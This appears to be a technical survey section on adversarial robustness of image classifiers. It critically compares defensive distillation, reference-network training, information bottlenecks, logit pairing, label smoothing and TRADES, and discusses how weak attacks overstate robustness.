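Defensive distillation combined soft targets from a teacher network with a high training temperature. Its apparent protection came from the temperature, and the teacher was unnecessary. In the 2015 results, the networks distilled at $T=1$ had soft targets without the high temperature. JSMA succeeded against them 91% of the time on MNIST and 92.78% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.89% against the undistilled CIFAR-10 network. Katzir and Elovici trained a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, without a teacher, then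 set the temperature to 1 for deployment. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched defensive distillation in accuracy and resistance to attack.

To show the value of the teacher's probabilities, Papernot and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on uniformly softened labels, with 0.9 for the right class and the same small value for each of the others. JSMA fooled this network 86% of the time, compared with about 1% for the distilled network. They credited the difference to the information about similar classes in the teacher's output. A simpler explanation is that inflated logits interfered with JSMA on the distilled network, and the network with uniform labels had none, assuming that it trained at the usual temperature of 1.

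The teacher's labels may not have been soft. Papernot and colleagues report that the largest probability from their CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.72 at $T=1$ and 0.11 at $T=40$, close to the 0.1 of a uniform guess. They presumably got these numbers by raising the temperature of a network after training it. A network trained at $T=40$ that still gave the right class a probability of only 0.11 would have a loss of 2.2, barely better than the 2.3 of a uniform guess. The teacher also trains at the high temperature, so its logits grow as the student's do. If they grow enough to cancel the temperature completely, the teacher's output at $T=100$ is as hard as an ordinary network's at $T=1$.

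These results support only the fairly narrow conclusion that training at a high temperature on clean images and deploying at $T=1$ does not make a network robust, with or without a teacher. Soft targets from an ordinary teacher, on clean images and at the normal temperature, did not stop even JSMA. But Carlini and Wagner's results do not apply to a student whose teacher is itself robust, or to one that has to match its targets on perturbed images. In the second case, the student can no longer satisfy the loss by inflating its logits. If a perturbed image lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary, larger logits make the student more confident in the wrong class and raise its loss, so it has to move the boundary. This works only if the attack used in training finds such images, and a network that masks its gradients from that attack can avoid the penalty.

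## Training against a reference network on clean and perturbed inputs

Defensive distillation trained the student only on clean images. In *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, Qian, Chen and Huang (2021) give the student a noisy or attacked image and train it to reproduce the output of an ordinary, undefended reference network on the clean original. They combine this method with adversarial training and an architecture called an information bottleneck. They also test these components separately, which makes the experiments informative even though the attacks are weak.

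### The information bottleneck

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, or about 25,000 bits. Its label, one of ten classes, contains at most 3.3 bits of information. Nearly everything in the image is therefore irrelevant to the label, and an attacker can exploit a network whose output depends on the irrelevant information.

An information bottleneck is an attempt to discard the irrelevant part. An encoder network turns the image $X$ into a shorter code $Z$, and a classifier network predicts the label $Y$ from the code alone. The ideal code solves

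$$\max\; I(Z;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Z;X) \le I_c,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other, and $I_c$ is a limit on how much the code may retain about the image. In practice, one maximises $I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$, and $\beta$ sets the price of each retained bit.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for images. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) replaced them with bounds that a network can optimise. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each image, and the classifier works from random samples drawn from it. The KL divergence between this distribution and a fixed one is an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$. The resulting networks seemed more robust than ordinary ones, but the finding has not held up well.

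Qian and colleagues estimate $I(Z;X)$ differently, using mutual information neural estimation (MINE). An extra network, the discriminator, is given an image and a code and learns to distinguish whether the code belongs to that image or to another one in the batch. The more easily the two cases can be distinguished, the more information the code contains about the image. Qian and colleagues prefer MINE because it doesn't force the codes to follow a Gaussian distribution.

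### The loss

Training begins with the reference network $f_R$, which learns from clean images and ordinary labels. For each training image $x_i$, Qian and colleagues then make an altered copy $x'_i$, either by adding random noise or by running an attack. The student sees only the altered copy. With encoder $f_E$, classifier $f_C$ and discriminator $f_D$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \big\|f_R(x_i) - f_C(f_E(x'_i))\big\|^2 \;+\; \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_{XZ}}[f_D] - \log \mathbb{E}_{P_X\otimes P_Z}\big[e^{f_D}\big]\Big).$$

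The squared distance between the student's output on the altered image and the reference's output on the clean one replaces $I(Z;Y)$. This distance does not use the true label, so if the reference misclassifies a training image, the student learns the mistake.

The term in brackets estimates $I(Z;X)$. Its first expectation is over images paired with their own codes, and its second is over images paired with codes from other images. For any particular discriminator, the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the true value falls. The Gaussian version uses an upper bound instead. The discriminator also has to raise the estimate while the encoder lowers it, but Qian and colleagues write only that they train all three networks jointly on one loss. They set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the term may not have much influence.

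For adversarial training, each batch of 100 images contains 50 with random noise and 50 under attack. Each attacked image has 0.3 times the weight of a noisy one, so the attacked images have 15/65, or 23%, of the total weight. This is fairly mild compared with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, who used attacked images alone.

### The claim about a smooth manifold

Qian and colleagues conclude that their training maps both clean and perturbed inputs "onto a smooth output manifold", which makes the student smoother and more robust. This manifold is the set of outputs the reference produces on clean images. They compare the method to a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted copy, except that their student reconstructs the reference's output instead of the image.

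They don't derive the claim, but part of it follows from the loss if the outputs are logits. Suppose the reference classifies $x$ correctly with margin $m$, and the student's output on $x'$ is within distance $r$ of the reference's output on $x$. Then the difference between any two of the student's logits is within $\sqrt2\,r$ of the same difference for the reference, so the student's margin on $x'$ is at least $m - \sqrt2\,r$. The student therefore classifies $x'$ correctly whenever the squared distance is below $m^2/2$, which is 4.5 for the cat picture with logits 6, 3 and 0, where $m=3$.

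The student also becomes flatter between its training points. If its outputs on a noisy copy and an attacked copy of an input are both within $r$ of the same target, they are within $2r$ of each other. Because the target keeps the margin near $m$, the student cannot become flatter by shrinking all of its logits, which would not improve the ratio $m/L$.

This argument doesn't require the reference to be smooth. Even if the reference had an adversarial example right next to every training image, the targets would be the same, because the method evaluates the reference only at the clean images. But the argument covers only the points that the training attack found, and it extends to test images only if the student generalises to them.

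### Differences from defensive distillation

Defensive distillation and the method of Qian and colleagues both use an ordinary network's outputs as targets. The main difference is that defensive distillation trains the student only on clean images, while Qian and colleagues also train it on perturbed ones. A perfect copy of the reference network would have the lowest possible loss in defensive distillation. It would do badly in Qian and colleagues' method because it would often misclassify a perturbed image, while the target is still the reference network's output for the clean original. To reduce this loss, the student has to differ from the reference network by giving the same output with or without the perturbation.

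The loss used by Qian and colleagues also has no temperature, so the student computes the same function in training and in use. This avoids the change in temperature that saturated the softmax of distilled networks.

Squared distance can also directly keep the student's logits on the same scale as the reference's. Suppose the student multiplies the cat picture's logits by 100, from 6, 3 and 0 to 600, 300 and 0. Its predicted class stays the same, but its squared distance from the reference's logits is $594^2 + 297^2$, or about 441,000. Training to minimize that distance would push the logits back toward the reference's scale, whereas the loss in defensive distillation let them grow with the temperature.

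It isn't clear that the student matches logits. Qian and colleagues describe the target as the output of the reference's "last hidden layer" and say it is not the logits used in knowledge distillation. But *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* defines logits as the outputs of the last hidden layer. Taken literally, the phrase could also mean the 512 features that come before the ten class scores, but then the loss would not train the student's final layer. The target is therefore almost certainly a vector of ten numbers, taken either before or after the softmax.

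If the squared distance is taken after the softmax, it constrains the scale of the student's logits much less. Multiplying the cat logits by 100 changes the probabilities from 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002 to 1, 0 and 0, a squared distance of only 0.005. Swapping the logits of dog and truck gives a squared distance of 18 when the student matches logits and 0.004 when it matches probabilities, so most of the information about similar classes would also have little effect. The argument about margins would then apply to probabilities and not to logits, and a student could still saturate its softmax on images that it classifies correctly.

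### What each ingredient contributes

Qian and colleagues ran every experiment five times. They attacked the finished networks with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD, using a step size of 0.01 on MNIST and 0.007 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network is a small convolutional network on MNIST and VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10. These are the average accuracies in per cent under PGD; the bottleneck rows all use MINE:

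| Network and training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.20 | 0.36 | 92.88 | 46.42 | 8.92 |
| Ordinary, distilled at T = 1 | 99.28 | 0.00 | 93.41 | 32.97 | 17.15 |
| Ordinary, reference | 99.35 | 0.14 | 90.51 | 41.69 | 14.60 |
| Ordinary, PGD | 99.17 | 88.34 | 90.24 | 67.08 | 44.79 |
| Ordinary, reference and PGD | 99.35 | 0.36 | 87.11 | 71.65 | 52.40 |
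| Bottleneck | 99.17 | 0.00 | 91.47 | 62.47 | 46.08 |
| Bottleneck, reference | 99.28 | 0.19 | 91.49 | 60.05 | 39.21 |
| Bottleneck, PGD | 99.04 | 85.51 | 74.55 | 56.32 | 38.94 |
| Bottleneck, reference and FGSM | 99.22 | 86.95 | 87.29 | 71.54 | 55.53 |
| Bottleneck, reference and PGD | 99.13 | 93.64 | 89.57 | 75.78 | 59.87 |

The reference alone does not protect the ordinary network. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, accuracy is 0.14% with the reference and 0.36% with no defence. On CIFAR-10 at 0.03, the reference lowers accuracy by 4.7 points. Its effect on the bottleneck networks varies. It makes the MINE version slightly worse on CIFAR-10, but raises the Gaussian version from 48.99% to 62.58%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, it raises the MINE version from 61.25% to 86.28%, but the ordinary network scores 87.36% with no defence, so the reference only recovers accuracy lost by adding the bottleneck.

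Adversarial training accounts for most of the reported robustness. PGD training without a reference raises the ordinary network's robustness from 0.36% to 88.34% on MNIST and from 46.42% to 67.08% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, adding the reference contributes another 4.6 points, and replacing the ordinary network with the bottleneck network adds 4.1 more, to reach 75.78%. On MNIST, the two changes together add 5.3 points, to reach 93.64%.

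The reference looks much better in a comparison within the bottleneck architecture, where it raises CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 56.32% to 75.78%. But the bottleneck trained on PGD examples with ordinary labels was a poor network, with only 74.55% clean accuracy, and the reference raises that by 15 points too. The squared distance to a fixed vector was probably an easier target for this architecture to learn, in which case much of the improvement comes from easier training rather than smoothness.

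In the table, the ordinary MNIST network trained with both the reference and PGD scores 0.36% under attack, the same as the undefended network, although PGD training alone gave 88.34%. Qian and colleagues don't comment on this strange result. At every radius and under both attacks, this network stays within about 8 points of the one trained with the reference alone, and under FGSM the two never differ by more than 0.15 points. It looks as if the network never trained on effective adversarial examples, perhaps because of a mistake in the experiment. If this guess is right, there is no valid MNIST test of combining the reference with adversarial training in an ordinary network.

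The table also contains no test of high-temperature defensive distillation. Qian and colleagues cite Papernot and colleagues for the distillation baseline but train it at $T=1$.

Qian and colleagues also claim that the reference network makes it safe to train on FGSM examples, which take little compute to generate. Training on these examples can cause label leaking, where a network does better on attacked images than on clean ones, because a single-step perturbation depends on the true label in a simple way that the network can learn to recognise. Their FGSM-trained student shows no such effect. On CIFAR-10, it scores 87.29% on clean images and 80.11% under FGSM at 0.03. However, they didn't train any network on FGSM examples with ordinary labels, so they cannot attribute this to the soft targets. The student's performance is 4.2 points lower than with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 0.03 and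 6.7 points lower on MNIST at 0.3, though they describe the two methods as comparable.

### Why the CIFAR-10 numbers are too high

The attack used for the table is too weak to measure a defence. Under 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, the undefended VGG16 keeps 46.42% accuracy. It should keep almost none, because the undefended networks in the two better-tested studies below score 0%.

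The FGSM results are even stranger. The undefended MNIST network keeps 86.57% accuracy at a radius of 0.3, where Mądry and colleagues found 6.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 0.06, the undefended network scores 76.88% under FGSM, higher than the PGD-trained network's 68.99%. The undefended network's accuracy also barely falls as the radius grows. Vanishing gradients would explain these results. When the loss gradient for an image is exactly zero, its sign is zero too, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged at any radius. Qian and colleagues didn't check for vanishing gradients, so this explanation is an inference, but either way their FGSM results are weak evidence about robustness.

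Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) report the same problem in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They trained undefended CIFAR-10 networks for 1,000 epochs without regularisation, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at the same step size of 0.007. Some exceeded the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. A stronger set of attacks, combining versions of PGD from AutoAttack with one that targets each wrong class, reduced every undefended network's accuracy to zero.

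Korshunova and colleagues' bottleneck networks did little better. On MNIST at a radius of 0.2, repeated PGD from new random starting points reduced accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, results for a related type, the conditional entropy bottleneck, varied widely between training runs, and the best run kept 15.8% accuracy under the strong attacks. They concluded that misleading gradients had led earlier work to overestimate the robustness of bottlenecks, but left open whether a bottleneck might help a little. They did not test MINE, a reference network or adversarial training, but it would be very surprising if Qian and colleagues' bottleneck, without any adversarial training, kept its 62.47% accuracy under the same attacks.

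The adversarially trained networks also score implausibly well. Qian and colleagues' VGG16 with ordinary PGD training reaches 67.08%, more than 20 points above the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, even though its training gave attacked images little weight. The full method's 75.78% exceeds the RobustBench record of 73.71%, although the bottleneck's encoder has only six convolutional layers. A more reasonable comparison is an 18-layer residual network trained without extra data, for which RobustBench lists 52.48%.

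The gap is wider at twice the radius. The full method keeps 59.87% at 0.06, or 15.3/255, after training at 0.03. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer network with PGD training scores 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. The networks and exact radii differ, and Qian and colleagues drew their own random test images. Differences of this kind would not account for a gap of 37 points.

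Randomness at test time is another possible source of error. During training, the MINE version gets its randomness from noise on the input, and the Gaussian version from sampling the code. Qian and colleagues don't say whether either version stays random during testing. If one does, an attacker has to average the gradient over many random draws at every step, because the gradient from a single draw can mislead. Qian and colleagues don't mention doing this. Korshunova and colleagues tested their MNIST bottlenecks both with 12 sampled codes per image and with the mean code alone, and the results differed.

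Qian and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, which was about a year old when they published, or any transfer or adaptive attack. They also didn't measure smoothness, though they could have estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant and margin and compared the ratios. Their only evidence for a smooth manifold is accuracy under FGSM and PGD.

The MNIST results are more credible because PGD does break the undefended network there. The improvement from 88.34% to 93.64% may well be real, but it also needs a stronger test. The absolute numbers on CIFAR-10 are almost certainly wrong, and the ranking could be too, because a weak attack doesn't overestimate every network's robustness by the same amount.

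### Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, had already tested a very similar loss, without a bottleneck, against AutoAttack. Their simplest version trains a student $R$ to match a frozen natural network $N$, one that has seen only clean images:

$$\min_R\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|R(x') - N(x)\big\|^2$$

Both outputs are logits, and $x'$ is a PGD example made against the student. As with Qian and colleagues, the student has to reproduce the clean output on an attacked image, and this loss doesn't use the label. Cui and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. They reasoned that a naturally trained network better captures which classes resemble each other. It might misclassify a dog as a cat, while an adversarially trained network can misclassify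 the dog as a truck.

In their main version, the natural network doesn't stay frozen. Both networks train together on

$$\min_{R,\,N}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|R(x') - N(x)\big\|^2 + H\big(y,\, \mathrm{softmax}(N(x))\big)\Big].$$

The cross-entropy keeps the natural network accurate on clean images. The matching term now updates both networks, so the natural network can move its logits toward values the student can reproduce under attack. The "learnable boundary" in the title refers to this adjustment. After training, only the student is of interest.

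The student was a 34-layer wide residual network and the natural network was a smaller 18-layer one, so the method doesn't depend on a more powerful teacher. On CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031, ordinary adversarial training scored 52.87%, the frozen version 55.40% and the learnable version 56.60%. The frozen version used two large networks as its reference and the learnable version used one small network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the student and reference together.

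Cui and colleagues also varied the loss. Adding a cross-entropy term on the true label for the student reduced its accuracy under PGD from 57.55% to 55.50%. Replacing the squared distance with a KL divergence gave 56.10%. Unlike the squared distance, the KL divergence ignores a constant added to every logit, but such a constant doesn't change the prediction, so it is unclear why matching logits works better. Sharing convolutional weights between the two networks reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by two to three points on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

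The main comparison is with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's own outputs on clean and attacked images. Cui and colleagues can add the same penalty to their own loss with a weight $\alpha$. These are their results under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
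| TRADES (α = 6) | 84.92 | 52.64 | 56.50 | 26.87 |
| Learnable boundary (α = 0) | 88.22 | 52.86 | 70.03 | 27.05 |
| Learnable boundary (α = 6) | 81.98 | 53.14 | 60.43 | 29.34 |

Without the penalty, the student is about as robust as TRADES, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. With the penalty, it gains 2.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and is still more accurate than TRADES on clean images. The robustness gain on CIFAR-10 is too small to be very meaningful, and most of it disappears if the comparison uses RobustBench's figure of 53.08% for TRADES.

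Results from a different combination give some support to the improvement on CIFAR-100. On RobustBench, a network of the same architecture trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, has 28.86% robust accuracy. Adding the learnable boundary raises this to 31.20% and increases clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The method helps more with 100 classes than with 10, which fits the idea that the natural network contributes information about similar classes, since there are more of them to confuse. Another loss has since reached 31.91% on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture and no extra data, so the method is no longer the best on that dataset.

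These results also show that PGD can exaggerate an improvement. On CIFAR-100, the student with $\alpha=6$ beat TRADES by 4.6 points under PGD but by only 2.5 under AutoAttack. With $\alpha=0$, the lead shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2. Cui and colleagues used a competent PGD attack, and their networks showed no obvious signs of masking. The $\alpha=0$ student, for example, kept 50.27% accuracy on examples transferred from a TRADES network, compared with 33.01% under direct PGD. If a reference inflates the apparent gain even under these conditions, the 4.6 points that Qian and colleagues measured for adding a reference to PGD training on CIFAR-10 could easily disappear under AutoAttack.

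### A frozen reference under AutoAttack

Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, come closest to giving Qian and colleagues' idea a proper test. Their reference $N$ is a frozen natural network with the same architecture as the student, and the student $R$ matches its logits on clean and attacked images alike:

$$\beta\Big[\big\|R(x)-N(x)\big\|^2 + \big\|R(x')-N(x)\big\|^2\Big] + \big\|R(x)-R(x')\big\|^2$$

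The last term pulls the student's own two outputs together. The other two do what Qian and colleagues' squared distance does, without the bottleneck and with clean images in place of noisy ones. Labels play no direct part in training the student. (Al-Najjar and colleagues average the squared differences over the logits, which changes only the scale.)

With 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and $\beta=0.2$, the student reached 86.33% clean accuracy and 50.56% under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training gave 84.96% and 47.17%, and TRADES 84.09% and 50.26%. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 62.25% and 24.20%, compared with 57.23% and 23.83% for TRADES. These are averages over three runs. The gains in robustness over TRADES are small enough that they might not be repeatable, but the gains in clean accuracy are clearer.

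The reference network seems to improve mostly clean accuracy. As $\beta$ rose from 0.05 to 0.4, giving the reference more weight, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 increased from 81.12% to 87.71% while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.90% to 48.97%. Al-Najjar and colleagues did not test the loss without its last term, which pulls the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs together, so the reference's own contribution to robustness is unknown. But TRADES has a similar term and achieves nearly the same robust accuracy with ordinary labels, which suggests that most of the robustness comes from this term.

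They also compared matching logits with matching probabilities, a choice that Qian and colleagues' method leaves ambiguous. At $\beta=0.2$ on CIFAR-10, matching logits gave accuracy 1.6 points higher on clean images and 1.1 points higher under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, matching probabilities gave the highest robust accuracy, 25.09%. The choice matters somewhat, but not enough to explain a score of 75.78%. Judging by these experiments, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 against a frozen natural reference would probably score around 50% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and I know of no reason why a bottleneck would add another 25 points.

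## Using the network's own clean outputs as the reference

A network can also serve as its own reference, with its output on a clean image as the target for its output on a perturbed copy. This avoids training a second network, but the targets change with every training step. A network that gave the same output for every image would match its own targets perfectly, so the loss also needs a label term. Two methods of this kind, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES, appeared within a year of each other. A longer attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with adversarial logit pairing to almost zero, while TRADES became a standard baseline.

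### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that ordinary adversarial training leaves out useful information. If an attack alters a picture of a cat so that the network sees a dog, the label tells the network that the altered picture still shows a cat. Nothing tells it that this is the same cat as before. They therefore added a term that pulls the two logit vectors together. For a clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, the loss is

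$$H(y,p(x)) + H(y,p(x')) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x')\big),$$

where $D$ is the $\ell_2$ distance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pairing. The training attack looks for an $x'$ that the network misclassifies, and ignores the pairing term.

For example, if the network swapped the dog and truck logits on the perturbed copy of a cat picture, the label terms would not change, but the pairing term would penalise the swap. Kannan and colleagues compared pairing to distilling knowledge from clean images into perturbed ones "and vice versa". The second direction is a drawback because the network can also reduce the distance by moving its clean output toward the perturbed one, which can't happen with a frozen reference.

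Kannan and colleagues' main result was on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where no earlier defence had withstood strong multi-step attacks. The attacker had full access to the network, could perturb each image within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 16/255, and had to make the network predict a particular wrong class. They chose targeted attacks because an untargeted attacker can succeed by making the network confuse two similar breeds of dog, which is not very meaningful. Accuracy here is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under the targeted attack.

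An ordinary network had 0.7% accuracy in the worst case over the attacks tested. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images raised this to 3.9%, and adding logit pairing raised it to 27.9%. A different architecture, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% with logit pairing. Accuracy on clean images was about 72%.

These attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. At the maximum step size, moving a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the allowed region takes eight steps, and crossing from one edge to the other takes sixteen. An attack that began in a poor direction therefore had almost no time to change direction.

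### The longer attack

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released, under the same threat model. The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the wrong class the attack had targeted. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

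Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the paired network's loss around individual test images, along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. In some plots, the loss was lower close to the image and had more bumps than an ordinary network's. PGD generally needed more steps to find adversarial examples for the paired network, but at a radius of 16/255 it still reduced both networks to roughly zero accuracy.

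Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network, but said their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The re-test therefore does not directly refute the 27.9% figure. It shows that one network trained with this method had no meaningful robustness, and that the ten-step limit in the original evaluation was far too low to detect such a failure.

Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the released method differed from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. It applied its label loss to clean images rather than only to perturbed ones, and its training attack targeted a particular wrong class instead of maximising the loss on the right one. Either difference could have contributed to the failure, but Engstrom and colleagues did not train networks to test this.

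### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less computation and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. They meant it as a control, to see how much of the benefit came from pairing an image with its own perturbed copy, and were surprised when it seemed to make networks robust. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly. With random noise added to the training images, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

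We have no good reason to expect robustness from either method. Shrinking all the logits leaves $m/L$ unchanged, and pairing a cat with a truck trains the network to reduce the difference that separates them.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with all three methods and attacked them with PGD, varying the step size, number of steps and number of random restarts. The table compares a common PGD setting with their strongest attack. The common setting uses one start, with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The strongest attack uses 200 steps and 10,000 starts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 starts on the others. The radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. Attacks on Tiny ImageNet aim at a random wrong class. All figures are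 accuracies in per cent.

| Training | MNIST, common | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, common | CIFAR-10, strongest | Tiny ImageNet, common | Tiny ImageNet, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, labels on clean images only | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
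| Adversarial training, half the images perturbed | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial training, all images perturbed | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing lost nearly all of their apparent robustness on every dataset. Mosbach and colleagues found that the loss around an image often had many local maxima, where PGD can get stuck. For some MNIST images, the attack succeeded from only a few of the 10,000 starting points. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, an attack with a single start will miss it 99.9% of the time, while one with 10,000 starts will almost certainly find it.

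Small gradients alone probably don't explain the failure of the weaker attack. PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless it rounds to zero. Misleading gradient directions are a better explanation, and they are consistent with the bumpy loss surfaces.

The same surfaces can also hinder attacks that don't use the network's gradients. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) agrees that logit squeezing seems to mask gradients, but maintains that it can slightly improve robustness against gradient-free attacks. In the MNIST experiment of Mosbach and colleagues, the squeezed network kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, but only 5.0% under PGD with restarts. Resistance to one gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence that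 squeezing helps.

Adversarial logit pairing did better. It improved accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet when added to adversarial training with half the images perturbed. When all the training images were perturbed, pairing lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST and made almost no difference elsewhere. Under the weaker attack, that MNIST loss had appeared as a gain of 1.4 points. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, which gives each MNIST accuracy a standard error of about one point. They were unsure whether even the remaining gains reflected real robustness.

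The version with labels only on clean images most closely resembles the network that Engstrom and colleagues broke. It kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and had the highest score on CIFAR-10, but fell to 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a Tiny ImageNet network released by Kannan and colleagues, reducing its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. The failure of adversarial logit pairing thus depends heavily on the dataset and the other terms in the loss.

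They could also partly test the objection to targeted training attacks. The table's networks were trained on Tiny ImageNet with attacks aimed at the least likely class. Switching to untargeted attacks raised the half-perturbed network from 9.4% to 17.9% and its paired version from 13.5% to 20.1%. The paired network with labels only on clean images rose from 0.8% to just 1.4%. Targeted training weakened the defence but was not the main reason for that network's collapse.

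### Label smoothing as a control

Label smoothing uses soft targets without a reference. It gives the correct class probability $1-\delta$ and divides $\delta$ equally among the other $K-1$ classes. Comparing against label smoothing therefore helps separate the effect of soft targets from the effect of information in a network's outputs.

The smoothed loss on a clean image is lowest when the right class leads each of the others by

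$$\ln\frac{(1-\delta)(K-1)}{\delta}$$

logits. With ten classes and $\delta = 0.1$, this is $\ln 81$, or 4.4. Label smoothing thus sets a target for the margin $m$ on training images but, like other soft targets on clean images, puts no direct limit on the local Lipschitz constant $L$.

Published results on label smoothing are mixed. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reports that it generally improves robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper's attacks include FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Kannan and colleagues found almost no benefit on ImageNet, where a ResNet-101 trained with label smoothing had 1.6% accuracy under PGD.

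A transfer attack shows fairly clearly that one heavily smoothed network was still vulnerable. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes PGD examples made against an ordinary network and tested on three others. Two adversarially trained networks classified 85.15% and 88.63% of them correctly, but the smoothed network classified only 8.15% correctly. The paper's explanation is that smoothing changes the direction of the gradient, so attacks on the smoothed network itself usually move in the wrong direction, although adversarial examples can still be found in other ways. The transfer result proves that those examples exist, while the gradient explanation is plausible but harder to verify.

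*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) tested whether smoothing helps a network that already trains on adversarial examples. It used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 1,000 steps of PGD and ten restarts. When the attack maximised the cross-entropy, smoothing raised accuracy from 52.31% to at most 53.02%. When it maximised the CW loss, smoothing raised accuracy from 50.55% to at most 50.90%, and the strongest smoothing left it slightly below 50.55%. Soft targets without a reference therefore added less than a percentage point in this test, and their largest gain was about twice as big under the cross-entropy attack as under the CW attack.

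### TRADES and the attack on its own penalty

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived a similar loss from a theoretical argument. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean inputs it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can change the prediction.

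Reducing one part can increase the other. In the paper's toy example, inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the correct class switches every time the input moves by $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

TRADES therefore trains on one term for each kind of error. Its loss is usually written as

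$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[H(y,p(x)) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

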